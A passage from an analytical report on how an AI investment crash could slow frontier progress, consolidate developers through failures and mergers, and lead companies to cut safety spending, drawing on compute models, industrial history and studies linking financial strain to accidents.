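(12/ln 2)·(2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 31.7

This is the source of the earlier figure of about 32 months if compute stopped growing on the first day. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, research speed would double every 24 months, and the length T would solve

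(24/ln 2)·(2^(T/24) − 1) = 31.7

which gives 22.5 months. Gan doesn't give these results, and the table adds some other cases calculated in the same way.

| What happens to compute | Length of the period in months |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months, as before | 18.0 |
| Keeps growing for 12 months, then stops | 19.2 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22.5 |
| Keeps growing for 6 months, then stops | 23.3 |
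| Stops at once, but research's share rises from 50% to 75% | 25.8 |
| Stops at once | 31.7 |
| Halves at once and stops growing | 44.8 |

Research's share stays at 50% in all but one of these cases, and the starting compute is unchanged in all but the last. In every case, the crash comes exactly when the period begins.

Existing chip orders make a large difference to the delay. If chips kept arriving for a year after the crash, the delay would be only about five weeks. A developer that had lost customers could also avoid nearly half of the delay by moving the chips that had served them to research, provided it could still pay its bills.

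These results are sensitive to the assumed 18 months. A milestone that would take 36 months to reach with compute growing as before would take 52 months if compute doubled every year and 121 months if it stopped growing. Distant milestones depend more on chips that nobody has bought yet, so a crash delays them far more than near ones.

### Can progress continue without more chips?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct published estimate. It studies the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task.

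In one model, the time horizon depends on training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows both sources of progress, and in the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be seven years for AI that completes them 80% of the time. These delays could happen without a crash, and a crash could start the slowdown earlier.

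The evidence for the model is thin. One of its predictions was tested on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute at a roughly constant rate, with some sign of levelling off in the largest models. This supports a link between training compute and capability, but leaves untested the more important assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows.

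Progress has also sped up since the 2025 forecast, which used a trend of time horizons doubling every seven months. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. If a working month is 167 hours, models are fewer than three doublings away from month-long tasks. They would get there in autumn 2027 at the current pace, or in mid-2028 at half that pace. A slowdown that caused a four-year delay in the 2025 forecast would now cause a delay of about nine months.

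If compute stopped growing, the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that growth in time horizons would gradually fall to zero. Software improvements could prevent that if they don't depend on ever more chips. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 each year. If that continued while a developer's compute stayed fixed instead of growing 2.2-fold a year, its effective compute would still grow at a little over half the previous rate.

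Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, AI that fully automated its own development could speed up progress even without new chips, and might produce far more advanced systems within months. Whitfill and colleagues assume this can't happen, so their results aren't evidence against it.

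A crash before AI can do most AI research would therefore slow the frontier much more than a later one. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, considers the earlier case. It suggests that if AI isn't a transformative commercial success by about 2029, training compute could grow three to four times more slowly than before, and repeating the six years of scaling since ChatGPT could take 20 to 25 years.

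Developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, so a drought on that scale looks less likely than it would have in 2025. A crash that ended within a year would probably delay the frontier by months at most, but one that kept investors away for several years could delay it by years, unless automated research had already made new chips much less important.

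## Would a crisis leave fewer frontier developers, and which ones?

A long crisis would probably leave fewer frontier developers. The record of other industries suggests that survival would depend more on access to money than on the quality of a developer's models. But a new owner can take over a developer's chips, staff and models and continue its work, so the number of independent companies can fall without the race slowing down.

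Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent competitors. It can happen when a company runs out of money and closes, sells itself cheaply to a rival before that point, or merges with a richer partner. A developer owned by a larger company may also close because its parent stops funding it, even if the parent can easily afford to continue.

### Car makers in the Great Depression

Between 1929 and 1933, American car output fell by 60% and the number of car plants by 42% (Langlois, 2019, *R&D and the American Corporation before World War II*). Average output per plant therefore fell by about 31%.

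Bresnahan and Raff (1991), in *Intra-Industry Heterogeneity and the Great Depression*, used census records of individual plants to study which ones closed. The closed plants differed from the survivors, most of which Bresnahan and Raff believed had adopted mass production and so had lower average costs. This suggests that the Depression eliminated the weakest plants. But among the plants that stayed open, production didn't shift towards those with lower costs, as it should have if costs determined which plants did well.

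Langlois reports that Lee (2015) reexamined the same records and found that, at least for passenger cars, size mattered far more than productivity, because larger companies could get finance more easily. Finance mattered in other industries too. Lee and Mezzanotti (2015) found in *Bank Distress and Manufacturing* that, after bank failures, industries that depended heavily on outside finance shrank by 21 to 27% more than those that didn't.

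During the Great Depression, the largest car companies, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, increased their combined share of American vehicle sales from 74% in 1929 to 87% in 1935, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Hausman examines the auto industry during the Great Depression* (2025). When sales recovered, the surviving companies grew and few new ones entered the market.

Large size wasn't necessary for survival in every industry. Radio output fell by 80% and more than half of the radio plants closed. Scott and Ziebarth (2015), in *The Determinants of Plant Survival in the U.S. Radio Equipment Industry*, found that economies of scale had little effect on which plants survived. Companies with their own brands and networks of suppliers and dealers did better. They had already paid for these and would lose them by closing, so it made sense to stay open as long as sales covered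 most of their running costs.

### When do recessions remove the weakest?

A recession could make an industry more productive by closing its worst businesses and moving their workers to better ones. *Reallocation in the Great Recession* (Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger, 2014) tested this on American factories between 1981 and 2010, comparing those with productivity one standard deviation above their industry's average with those one standard deviation below it.

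In a normal year, employment grew about 11 percentage points faster at the better factories than at the worse ones, counting closures as job losses. In earlier recessions, the gap widened to more than 15 points in places where unemployment rose sharply. In the Great Recession of 2007–09, it was only about 12 points in places with an equally sharp rise. The pattern looked similar among young companies, but there were too few of them to be sure.

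Foster and colleagues also estimated how much this movement of jobs raised average productivity. The gain was about 2.1% in a normal year and 2.9% in an earlier sharp downturn, but only 2.1% where the Great Recession hit hardest. Unlike earlier recessions, the Great Recession did not speed up the removal of weak factories.

A likely reason is that the Great Recession began as a financial crisis. When credit is scarce, a good company with large debts may fail while a mediocre one with cash survives. Foster and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't prove it. They also describe a theory by Barlevy that the most productive companies borrow the most, so a credit crunch can hurt them more than it hurts weaker ones.

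Across the whole economy, most of the net job losses in the Great Recession also came from companies creating fewer jobs, especially young companies, whereas in earlier downturns most came from a rise in the number of existing jobs lost.

Which AI developers failed would depend on the kind of crisis. If customers became more selective while investors stayed willing to lend, developers with poor models would probably fail first. If investors fled, the fastest-growing developers could be in more danger than slower-growing ones with a rich parent company. Neither kind of crisis would favour careful developers unless customers or investors were willing to pay for caution.

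### Memory-chip makers after 2008

Memory chips may be a better comparison than cars, because memory makers, like AI developers, spend billions on equipment that soon goes out of date. By early 2009, the price of DRAM, the main memory in computers, had fallen by more than 80% in two years and was below the cost of making it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Bailouts for Memory Makers*.

The German memory-chip maker Qimonda went bankrupt despite a rescue plan worth about €325 million from its parent company Infineon, the state of Saxony and a Portuguese bank. Large shareholders of the Korean memory-chip maker Hynix, including its bank, offered it new money and more time to repay its debts, and it survived.

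The Japanese DRAM maker Elpida lasted until 2012, when it filed for bankruptcy. McKinsey's *Memory* attributes its failure to low prices and a strong yen, which made its costs too high when demand fell. Yet in the quarter it filed, Elpida overtook the American company Micron for third place in the DRAM market, with a 12.6% share, according to CDRinfo's *Bankruptcy-Bound Elpida Dethrones Micron from Third Rank in DRAM Market*.

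A few months later, Micron agreed to buy Elpida, which had $5.6 billion of debt. Micron paid $2.5 billion and could spread $1.75 billion of that over seven years without interest (Venkatesh and Abbott, in *Micron acquires bankrupt Elpida to consolidate DRAM market*). The purchase expanded Micron's DRAM production by nearly 50% for far less than new factories would have cost, as AnandTech's *Micron To Acquire Elpida For $2.5 Billion* points out. Elpida's factories kept working, so the industry lost a competitor but little of its capacity.

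Rich parent companies didn't always save their memory-chip businesses. Hitachi, IBM, LG Electronics, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Texas Instruments all left the market because profits were low and unpredictable. Because they had other products to sell, they could leave the memory business and survive.

In 2009, an analyst told IEEE Spectrum that he had never believed the industry would shrink to two or three companies, because new makers had replaced the departing ones after every previous glut. His account of the past was nearly right, but his prediction was wrong, and Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) ended up with more than 90% of the market.

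### How many AI developers are there to lose?

The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD, and the number of models they offered rose from 22 to 453. Only eight of the 47 developers had the best model available at its price. Those eight would have remained even if the other 39 had closed, so a wave of failures among AI companies might hardly change the race.

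The suppliers of cloud computing and AI chips are more concentrated than the developers. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the world's cloud computing market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips that train AI models. A developer that lost a supplier's support in a crisis would have few alternatives.

AI prices have fallen almost as fast as memory prices did before the shakeout. The OECD found that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Better software and chips have also made the models cheaper to run, and demand has grown enormously, so the fall in prices isn't in itself a sign of trouble. It would become a sign of trouble if demand stopped growing, because developers with spare chips would have a strong reason to cut prices further to keep them in use.

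Among leading developers, Google is the least likely to run out of money and OpenAI is probably the most likely. Meta resembles the conglomerates that made memory chips. Its advertising revenue could fund AI research for years, but the company could also decide that the research wasn't worth the money and still have a business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fall back on. Like the radio makers with established brands, they would have good reason to continue as long as they could pay their running costs.

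### Mergers and staff deals

Consolidation has already started, even in a boom. In February 2026, Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into SpaceX. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk was on both sides of the deal, so these figures are weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid.

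xAI needed the money. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* shows that SpaceX's AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter AI accounted for $7.7 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending, and the company's cash fell from $24.8 billion to $15.9 billion. The merger let profits from Starlink pay for AI, and The Decoder's *Musk merges money losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* notes that it also gave xAI a way to reach stock market investors.

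So the merger removed an independent company but kept a frontier developer in the race, and that developer is probably better able to survive than before. By the third quarter, AI was bringing in more revenue than Starlink, Gerut reported, partly because SpaceX was renting out computing capacity and had bought Cursor, which makes AI coding software. Musk may also merge SpaceX with Tesla, his car company. In October he said the two companies had formed committees to discuss it, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘The Fix Is In’ in AI*.

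Large companies have also absorbed start-ups without buying them. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June. In August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. All three start-ups remained separate companies, but they stopped competing to build the most capable models. Training those models had become too expensive for them, even though investors were putting large sums into AI.

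Deals to hire a developer's researchers and license its models, instead of buying the company, would be even more attractive in a crisis. A company that buys a failing developer normally takes on its debts and compute contracts. These deals can leave both with the old company, along with its shareholders.

### Who could buy a failing developer?

Few companies could afford OpenAI or Anthropic even after a crash. If OpenAI's value fell 90% from $1.25 trillion, the company would still cost $125 billion, about as much as Alphabet's quarterly revenue. A buyer could pay in its own shares, as SpaceX did for xAI, and this would help if valuations had fallen across the whole industry. It could also wait for the developer to go bankrupt. American law lets a bankrupt company abandon many of its contracts, although its suppliers could claim compensation from its remaining assets.

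The obvious buyers are companies that already own a stake in the developer or supply its compute, which suggests Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon or Google for Anthropic. SpaceX and Meta might also want to buy either one. The US government can legally block foreign takeovers on national security grounds. It would almost certainly stop a Chinese company from buying either developer and might object to other foreign buyers.

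Competition law would also affect who could buy a failing developer. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, but the courts recognise an exception for failing companies. The company must be close to collapse and have little hope of recovering through bankruptcy, and it must have looked seriously for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Amazon would therefore find it easier than Google to buy Anthropic under this exception, because Google's Gemini models compete directly with Claude. Google would have its best chance if nobody else made a reasonable offer.

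If the company being acquired isn't failing, whether a court allowed the merger would depend heavily on how it defined the market. The merger would seem harmless if the court counted all 47 language-model developers, but not if it counted only the eight leading ones.

Hiring a developer's staff is harder to prevent. In 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, which gave it the power to intervene, but it cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. It might not clear a similar deal involving a leading developer. Even then, the researchers would already be working elsewhere by the time a regulator decided, and it couldn't order them to go back.

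### Would an American crash help China?

Chatham House argued in December 2025 that a crash would leave fewer frontier developers. American developers that lost their investors would shrink, raise their prices and turn to military contracts, leaving much of the world market to cheaper Chinese models. China could withstand the crash better because its AI funding comes from the state as well as private investors, and because its developers prefer to build small, cheap models that anyone can download rather than promise revolutionary breakthroughs.

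On this account, the gains would last. Chinese companies could include AI in the digital infrastructure China is building abroad, and the more systems a country built on Chinese models, the more it would cost to switch. China has already used low prices to win foreign markets for mobile phones, solar panels and electric cars.

The argument about prices is sensible, but it depends on surviving American developers having to charge more. A crash could also leave them with cheap data centres, and a company such as Google could cut prices to win its failed rivals' customers.

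Progress in language models has sped up since Chatham House described them as reaching a "performance plateau", so this premise of the argument no longer holds. A plateau would have removed the main reason for investing in them. A crash could still happen if revenue disappointed investors, but the industry's products would be improving quickly, and American developers would have more to offer when investors returned.

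China's state funding would also offer only partial protection, because a global downturn would reduce the exports and tax revenue that support it.

An American crash would probably help China's market share more than its position in the race to build the best AI. China could win most of the customers in developing countries and still be behind at the frontier. It would catch up there only if American progress slowed by more than Chinese progress did, and an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers that learn from American models.

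### Would fewer developers race less?

The models of racing suggest that risk rises with the number of developers, but they mostly compare developers of equal strength, and a crisis would also change developers' relative strength.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. If a leader has 80% of the total and five followers have 4% each, the leader gains little by speeding up, because a 10% improvement in its performance raises its chance of winning from 80% to only 81.5%. With two equal developers, the same improvement by either one raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%. The gain from speeding up is about 60% larger in this case than for the leader of six.

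The effect of a merger on the race therefore depends on who buys whom. Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the industry's compute. If the largest buys the smallest, it will have 70% and its remaining rival 30%. If the second-largest buys the smallest instead, the two survivors will have 50% each. Similarly, if Google bought a struggling OpenAI, the leader could have more room to be careful, whereas if Microsoft bought it, Google could face a stronger rival. Competition law generally favours the buyer that preserves more competition, which may not be the buyer that would make the race less intense.

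Failures can also narrow the gap between rivals by spreading knowledge. When a developer dismisses its researchers, many will join competitors and bring their knowledge of its methods. A company that had kept its best ideas secret would quickly lose that advantage.

Some of those researchers may start companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and people are still leaving large developers to do the same. Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for a new company called Discovery Loop and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Newcomers can also save money by starting from other developers' free models, and after a crash they could rent chips more cheaply.

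But $1.2 billion is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for one month of compute, and Dean, who has one of the best reputations in the field, raised it during a boom. In a crisis, researchers and chips would be easier to find, but investors would be much harder to find. New frontier developers would probably have to wait for the recovery and then compete with survivors that had already bought the best of what the failed companies left behind, roughly as people hoping to start car companies in 1934 did.

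## Do companies in other industries cut safety when money is short?

A developer can survive a crisis and still be short of money for years. In other industries, companies that are short of money tend to have more accidents than comparable companies with more cash. But accidents also rise in booms, when companies are in a hurry, so a slump can make an industry safer even though its companies have less to spend.

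### Why a company might cut safety, or protect it

Suppose a factory's maintenance costs $10 million a year, and skipping it creates a 5% chance of an accident that does $400 million of damage. Maintenance prevents $20 million of expected damage, so it's worth doing. But the owners can lose no more than the company is worth. If the company is worth $300 million, skipping maintenance costs them an average of $15 million, so they will pay for the maintenance. If a bad year reduces the company's value to $100 million, skipping maintenance costs them an average of only $5 million, so they gain by skipping it. Lenders, insurers and the accident's victims would bear the other $300 million of damage.

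A company may skip maintenance because it can't raise the money, even when skipping it would leave the owners worse off. Cutting safety is tempting because the saving is immediate, while the harm may come years later or never. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) points out that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety. Serious accidents are also so rare that managers find it hard to show investors what the money achieves. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

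On the other hand, an accident could put a company out of business if it has little money to repair the damage, and customers, insurers and regulators may punish it for carelessness. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) covers 816 recalls of cars, food, medicines and other products by companies regulated in the United States. Over the 11 trading days around the announcement, the recalling company's shares fell by an average of 1.72% after adjusting for the market, a loss of about $286 million. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each injury to a worker costs $99,000, including the higher wages that people demand for dangerous work.

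### Companies under strain

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

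This estimate just misses significance at the 5% level. But it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so the pattern doesn't arise simply because some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents.

The effect was at least twice as large for small airlines, while large ones showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may leave them less freedom to cut safety. Fatal accidents were too rare to measure well, at about one per airline every six years.

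Cohn and Wardlaw studied 43,721 annual injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries weren't linked to later debt, so the accidents probably weren't causing the borrowing.

But companies choose how much to borrow, so something else could have affected both their debt and their injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore also studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows their estimates of how much injuries would change if a company's annual cash flow rose or fell by one standard deviation (14.6% of its assets).

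| Event | Companies affected | Estimated change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad, which gained cash | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due, which lost cash | 11.9% more |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies' other businesses, which gained cash when oil rose | 8.4% fewer |

The events changed cash flow by much less than this. In the first two cases, Cohn and Wardlaw observed differences in injuries of under 3%, then scaled them up. Each test also has weaknesses. The companies with large debts due in 2008 already differed from the others before the crisis, and the oil test depends on workplaces belonging to just 19 oil companies. The three results are more convincing together, because it's hard to think of one hidden cause that would produce them all.

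Debt seems to make products less safe as well. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that more indebted companies were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began were also more likely to recall products, and did so more often.

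Lenders may be part of the cause. A company that breaks the terms of a loan gives its lenders more power over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened after such breaches and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. However, Filer and Golbe (2003), whom Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations, though their sample was small.

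### Why booms are dangerous too

When the price of a metal rises, the mines that produce it become more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied American mines producing 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. World markets set the prices, so no single mine could influence them. After a 1% price rise, a mine's total working hours rose 0.33% the next quarter, and injuries per full-time worker rose 0.15%. At that rate, a 20% price rise would mean roughly 3% more injuries for the same amount of work. Government inspectors also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price.

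Charles and colleagues explain this with a model in which a company chooses its output, q, and its safety equipment, E, to maximize

pq − κA − RE

Here p is the price of the metal, A is the number of accidents, κ (kappa) is the company's cost per accident, and R is the cost per unit of safety equipment. Accidents rise with output and fall with equipment and training. Training takes workers away from production, so a company that wants more output trains them less.

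A higher price makes output more valuable, so the company produces more and trains less, which raises accidents. It also improves the company's finances, which lowers R and leads the company to buy more equipment, reducing accidents. Only data can show which effect is stronger. In the mines, the first was stronger, so higher prices led to more accidents.

Charles and colleagues isolated the effect of extra cash by studying mines whose owners also mine other metals. If the price of silver rises, a gold mine whose owner also mines silver may receive some of the extra cash, but its gold is worth no more than before, so the company has no new reason to speed up work there. A 1% rise in the prices of metals from a company's other mines led to 0.021% fewer injuries at the mine being studied. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't produce had no effect.

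If the prices of all of a company's metals fell by 10%, these estimates imply that injuries at a mine with sister mines would fall by about 1%. The fall in the mine's own price would reduce injuries by about 1.2%, while the loss of cash from the sister mines would increase them by about 0.2%. If only the sister mines' prices fell, injuries at the mine would rise by about 0.2%.

Higher prices should help finances most at mines with no sister mines to supply cash. When prices rose, injuries at these mines did rise only about half as much as at other mines, although the difference isn't quite significant at the 5% level.

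Rushed production can harm customers as well as workers. According to Shah, Ball and Netessine's *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, how intensively a car plant uses its capacity is one of the causes of later recalls for manufacturing faults.

### Do workers hide their injuries in recessions?

Recorded workplace accidents fall in recessions. *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) attributes this pattern in 16 OECD countries to underreporting. When jobs are scarce, workers report fewer accidents because doing so may damage their reputation and put them among the first to be dismissed.

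Boone and van Ours found in *Cyclical Fluctuations in Workplace Accidents* that the rate of fatal accidents, which employers can't easily hide, didn't move with the business cycle. Austrian records more directly support the explanation that fear of dismissal discourages workers from reporting accidents. In *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011), workers who had reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later, and workers who thought dismissals were likely reported fewer moderate accidents.

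Fear of dismissal can't fully explain the pattern in the mines, because severe injuries, which are harder to conceal, also rose with metal prices, as did injuries from sudden events such as a blow from a falling object. Inspectors found the violations during routine inspections, so that evidence didn't depend on workers' reports. New workers' inexperience wasn't the whole reason either, because injuries also rose among people who had been at the mine for more than six months.

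Under-reporting probably explains much of the recorded drop in moderate injuries across whole economies. But work can also become safer in a slump, particularly in industries where high demand makes people rush. The flat death rate doesn't rule this out, because deaths are so few that a small change could go unnoticed.

### Strain in one company and a slump in an industry

The studies of airlines and indebted companies address a different question from the study of mines, so their results can differ without contradicting it. Rose's main analysis adjusts for anything that affected all airlines in a given year, and Cohn and Wardlaw's adjusts for anything that affected a whole industry. These adjustments allow a comparison of poorer and richer companies in the same conditions, but they also remove most of the effect of an industry-wide slump. The results therefore can't show whether accidents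 rise when every company becomes poorer at once. Data from 1955 to 1986 show no link between the American airline industry's overall profitability and its accident rate.

When a company loses money but its industry doesn't, its customers still want their orders on time, and rivals will take its business if it is late. It has less to spend on safety but just as much reason to hurry. In a slump, the whole industry has less money but also fewer orders, so workers have less reason to rush and more time for training and repairs. In the mines, having less reason to hurry improved safety more than having less money harmed it. That may not be true in every industry, and even in a slump, the companies with the most debt may become more dangerous while the average company becomes safer.

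Pressure to reach a financial target can be dangerous even for a company that isn't in trouble. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. For every 10% that an airline's financial performance was above or below its goal, an accident was 7% less likely. On this evidence, airlines close to their goals were the most likely to have accidents, perhaps because a small saving could determine whether they met those goals.

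This fits poorly with Rose's finding that higher profits simply go with fewer accidents. But Caskey and Ozel (2017), cited by Charles and colleagues, found a pattern similar to Madsen's in other companies. Companies that only just met investors' earnings forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. An AI developer that has recently gone public might feel the same pressure to meet forecasts, even with plenty of cash.

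### How much of this applies to AI?

If investors abandoned OpenAI while its customers and rivals carried on as before, OpenAI would be in a similar position to the companies in the strain studies. A collapse in demand for AI would be more like a fall in metal prices. Mines sell at a world price and don't race one another, so a mine can slow down and still have its gold to dig later. A developer that slows down may lose its place to a rival, so a slump would relieve the pressure on AI developers less than it did on mines. In Gan's model, a slump wouldn't relieve the pressure at all if the winner's and losers' rewards fell by the same proportion.

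The size of the effects carries over to AI even less well. A few per cent more injuries after a loss of cash doesn't imply a few per cent more risk of an AI catastrophe. Rose's airlines had about 120 fatal accidents in three decades, too few for precise results, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to study. An airline that cuts maintenance may notice more minor faults before a crash, but a developer that cuts research on a harm no AI system has yet caused may see no change for years. Its lenders and customers wouldn't see a change either, so they could hardly punish the developer for the cut.

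Most victims of an AI catastrophe would also have no dealings with the company responsible. Miners can demand higher pay for dangerous work, and car buyers can choose another brand, but people who don't work for a developer or use its products have neither option. In the factory example, the owners of a company worth $300 million lose $300 million whether an accident does $400 million of damage or $4 billion. Once the possible damage exceeds a developer's value, even greater damage gives its owners no further financial reason to be careful. If that value crashed, they would have less to lose and so less financial reason to prevent an accident.

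A struggling AI developer's rivals might have some interest in preventing it from causing a disaster. Kini and colleagues' earlier paper found that a recall also slightly reduced the value of the recalling company's rivals, possibly because investors expected tighter regulation for everyone. A serious AI accident could likewise hurt the whole industry. But that gives the struggling developer little reason to be careful, since much of the harm would fall on its competitors. The paper also found that companies with a larger market share had more recalls, even after accounting for company size. If a wave of failures and mergers among AI companies leaves customers with fewer alternatives, they may have less power to punish the remaining companies for unsafe products.

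The evidence applies best to everyday failures, such as harmful advice or weak security, where customers can complain, leave or sue. For rarer dangers, the most useful lesson from the mines may be that safety takes both money and time. A developer short of cash may cut purchases such as compute for safety research (comparable to a mine's safety equipment), while one in a hurry may cut slow work such as long tests that delay a release (comparable to training miners).

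## Which safety spending would AI developers cut, and what protects it?

In a crisis, AI developers would probably cut long-term safety research first, because it brings in no revenue and they don't need it to comply with the law or launch their next product. They have more reason to keep safety work that customers or regulators demand, or that they must finish to release products on schedule. But the best-known retreats from safety commitments happened when money was plentiful, so a cash shortage is not the only threat to safety work.

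### How much do developers spend on safety?

No frontier developer regularly publishes how much money, staff and compute it devotes to safety. If one halved its safety budget, outsiders might not notice.

Most of the published numbers cover one team at OpenAI, Superalignment, which studied how to control AI more intelligent than people. It had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it in May 2024 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Fortune (2024) named eight other safety researchers who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16.

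Google DeepMind researchers wrote in 2024 that their AGI safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but they gave no headcount. Anthropic's $9.7 billion of research compute in the first half of 2026 covers both capability and safety research. Figures for Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers are even scarcer.

Even a published safety budget would be hard to interpret, because much safety work also improves the product. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research, including $800 million on training its models to behave well and $200 million on long-term alignment research. It could truthfully report spending 10% on safety, or 2% if it counted only the long-term research. If it used the broader definition and then halved its long-term research, the reported share would fall only to about 9%.

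### Who would object to a cut?

| Safety work | Examples | Who would object to a cut | Risk of cuts in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work customers pay for | Preventing bad advice, protecting data | Customers | Moderate, since budgets fall with sales |
| Work the law requires | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Regulators | Low, but developers may do only the minimum |
| Work needed for release | Tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse | Managers and outside testers | Moderate, mostly from haste |
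| Long-term research | Controlling AI more capable than people | Mainly the researchers | High |

Researchers can protect long-term work by threatening to leave. In the 2026 opinion essay *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, mhdempsey calls this threat the last real constraint on developers and expects it to weaken as AI learns to do the researchers' jobs. A crisis could weaken it sooner, because researchers have less power over their employer when they can't easily find another job or raise money for a start-up.

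### The technology downturn of 2022–23

Rising interest rates and weak advertising led technology companies to lay off many workers in 2022 and 2023. Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought with heavy borrowing, laid off about half of its staff in November 2022. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, said the cuts took only about 15% of his department, which handled abuse and illegal content. But Twitter laid off nearly all of a team that researched harm caused by its algorithms. Advertisers and regulators would quickly notice more abuse on the site, but they were much less likely to notice the loss of the research. Later cuts went deeper into trust and safety too.

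Twitter made its cuts mainly for financial reasons, but competition seems to have mattered more at Microsoft. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020. The company was cutting 10,000 jobs while investing billions in OpenAI. An executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI.

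These teams mostly worked on everyday harms rather than catastrophes, so what happened to them is better evidence of how managers choose what to cut than of how much managers would cut from alignment research.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20%?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised the Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to that amount. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and its executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between those reviews.

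The promise was vague enough to be hard to break. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. It also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, 20% of the 2023 total would be 9% of the total a year later and less than 1% after four years.

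OpenAI had recently secured a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, but it didn't have enough chips for everything its staff wanted to do. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Internal politics probably made the team's chip shortage worse. Sutskever, who was also on the board, voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage became worse after this, while another said it had existed from the start.

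After the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied much more on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. OpenAI was shifting effort from long-term research towards work needed for release. A developer short of money might do the same.

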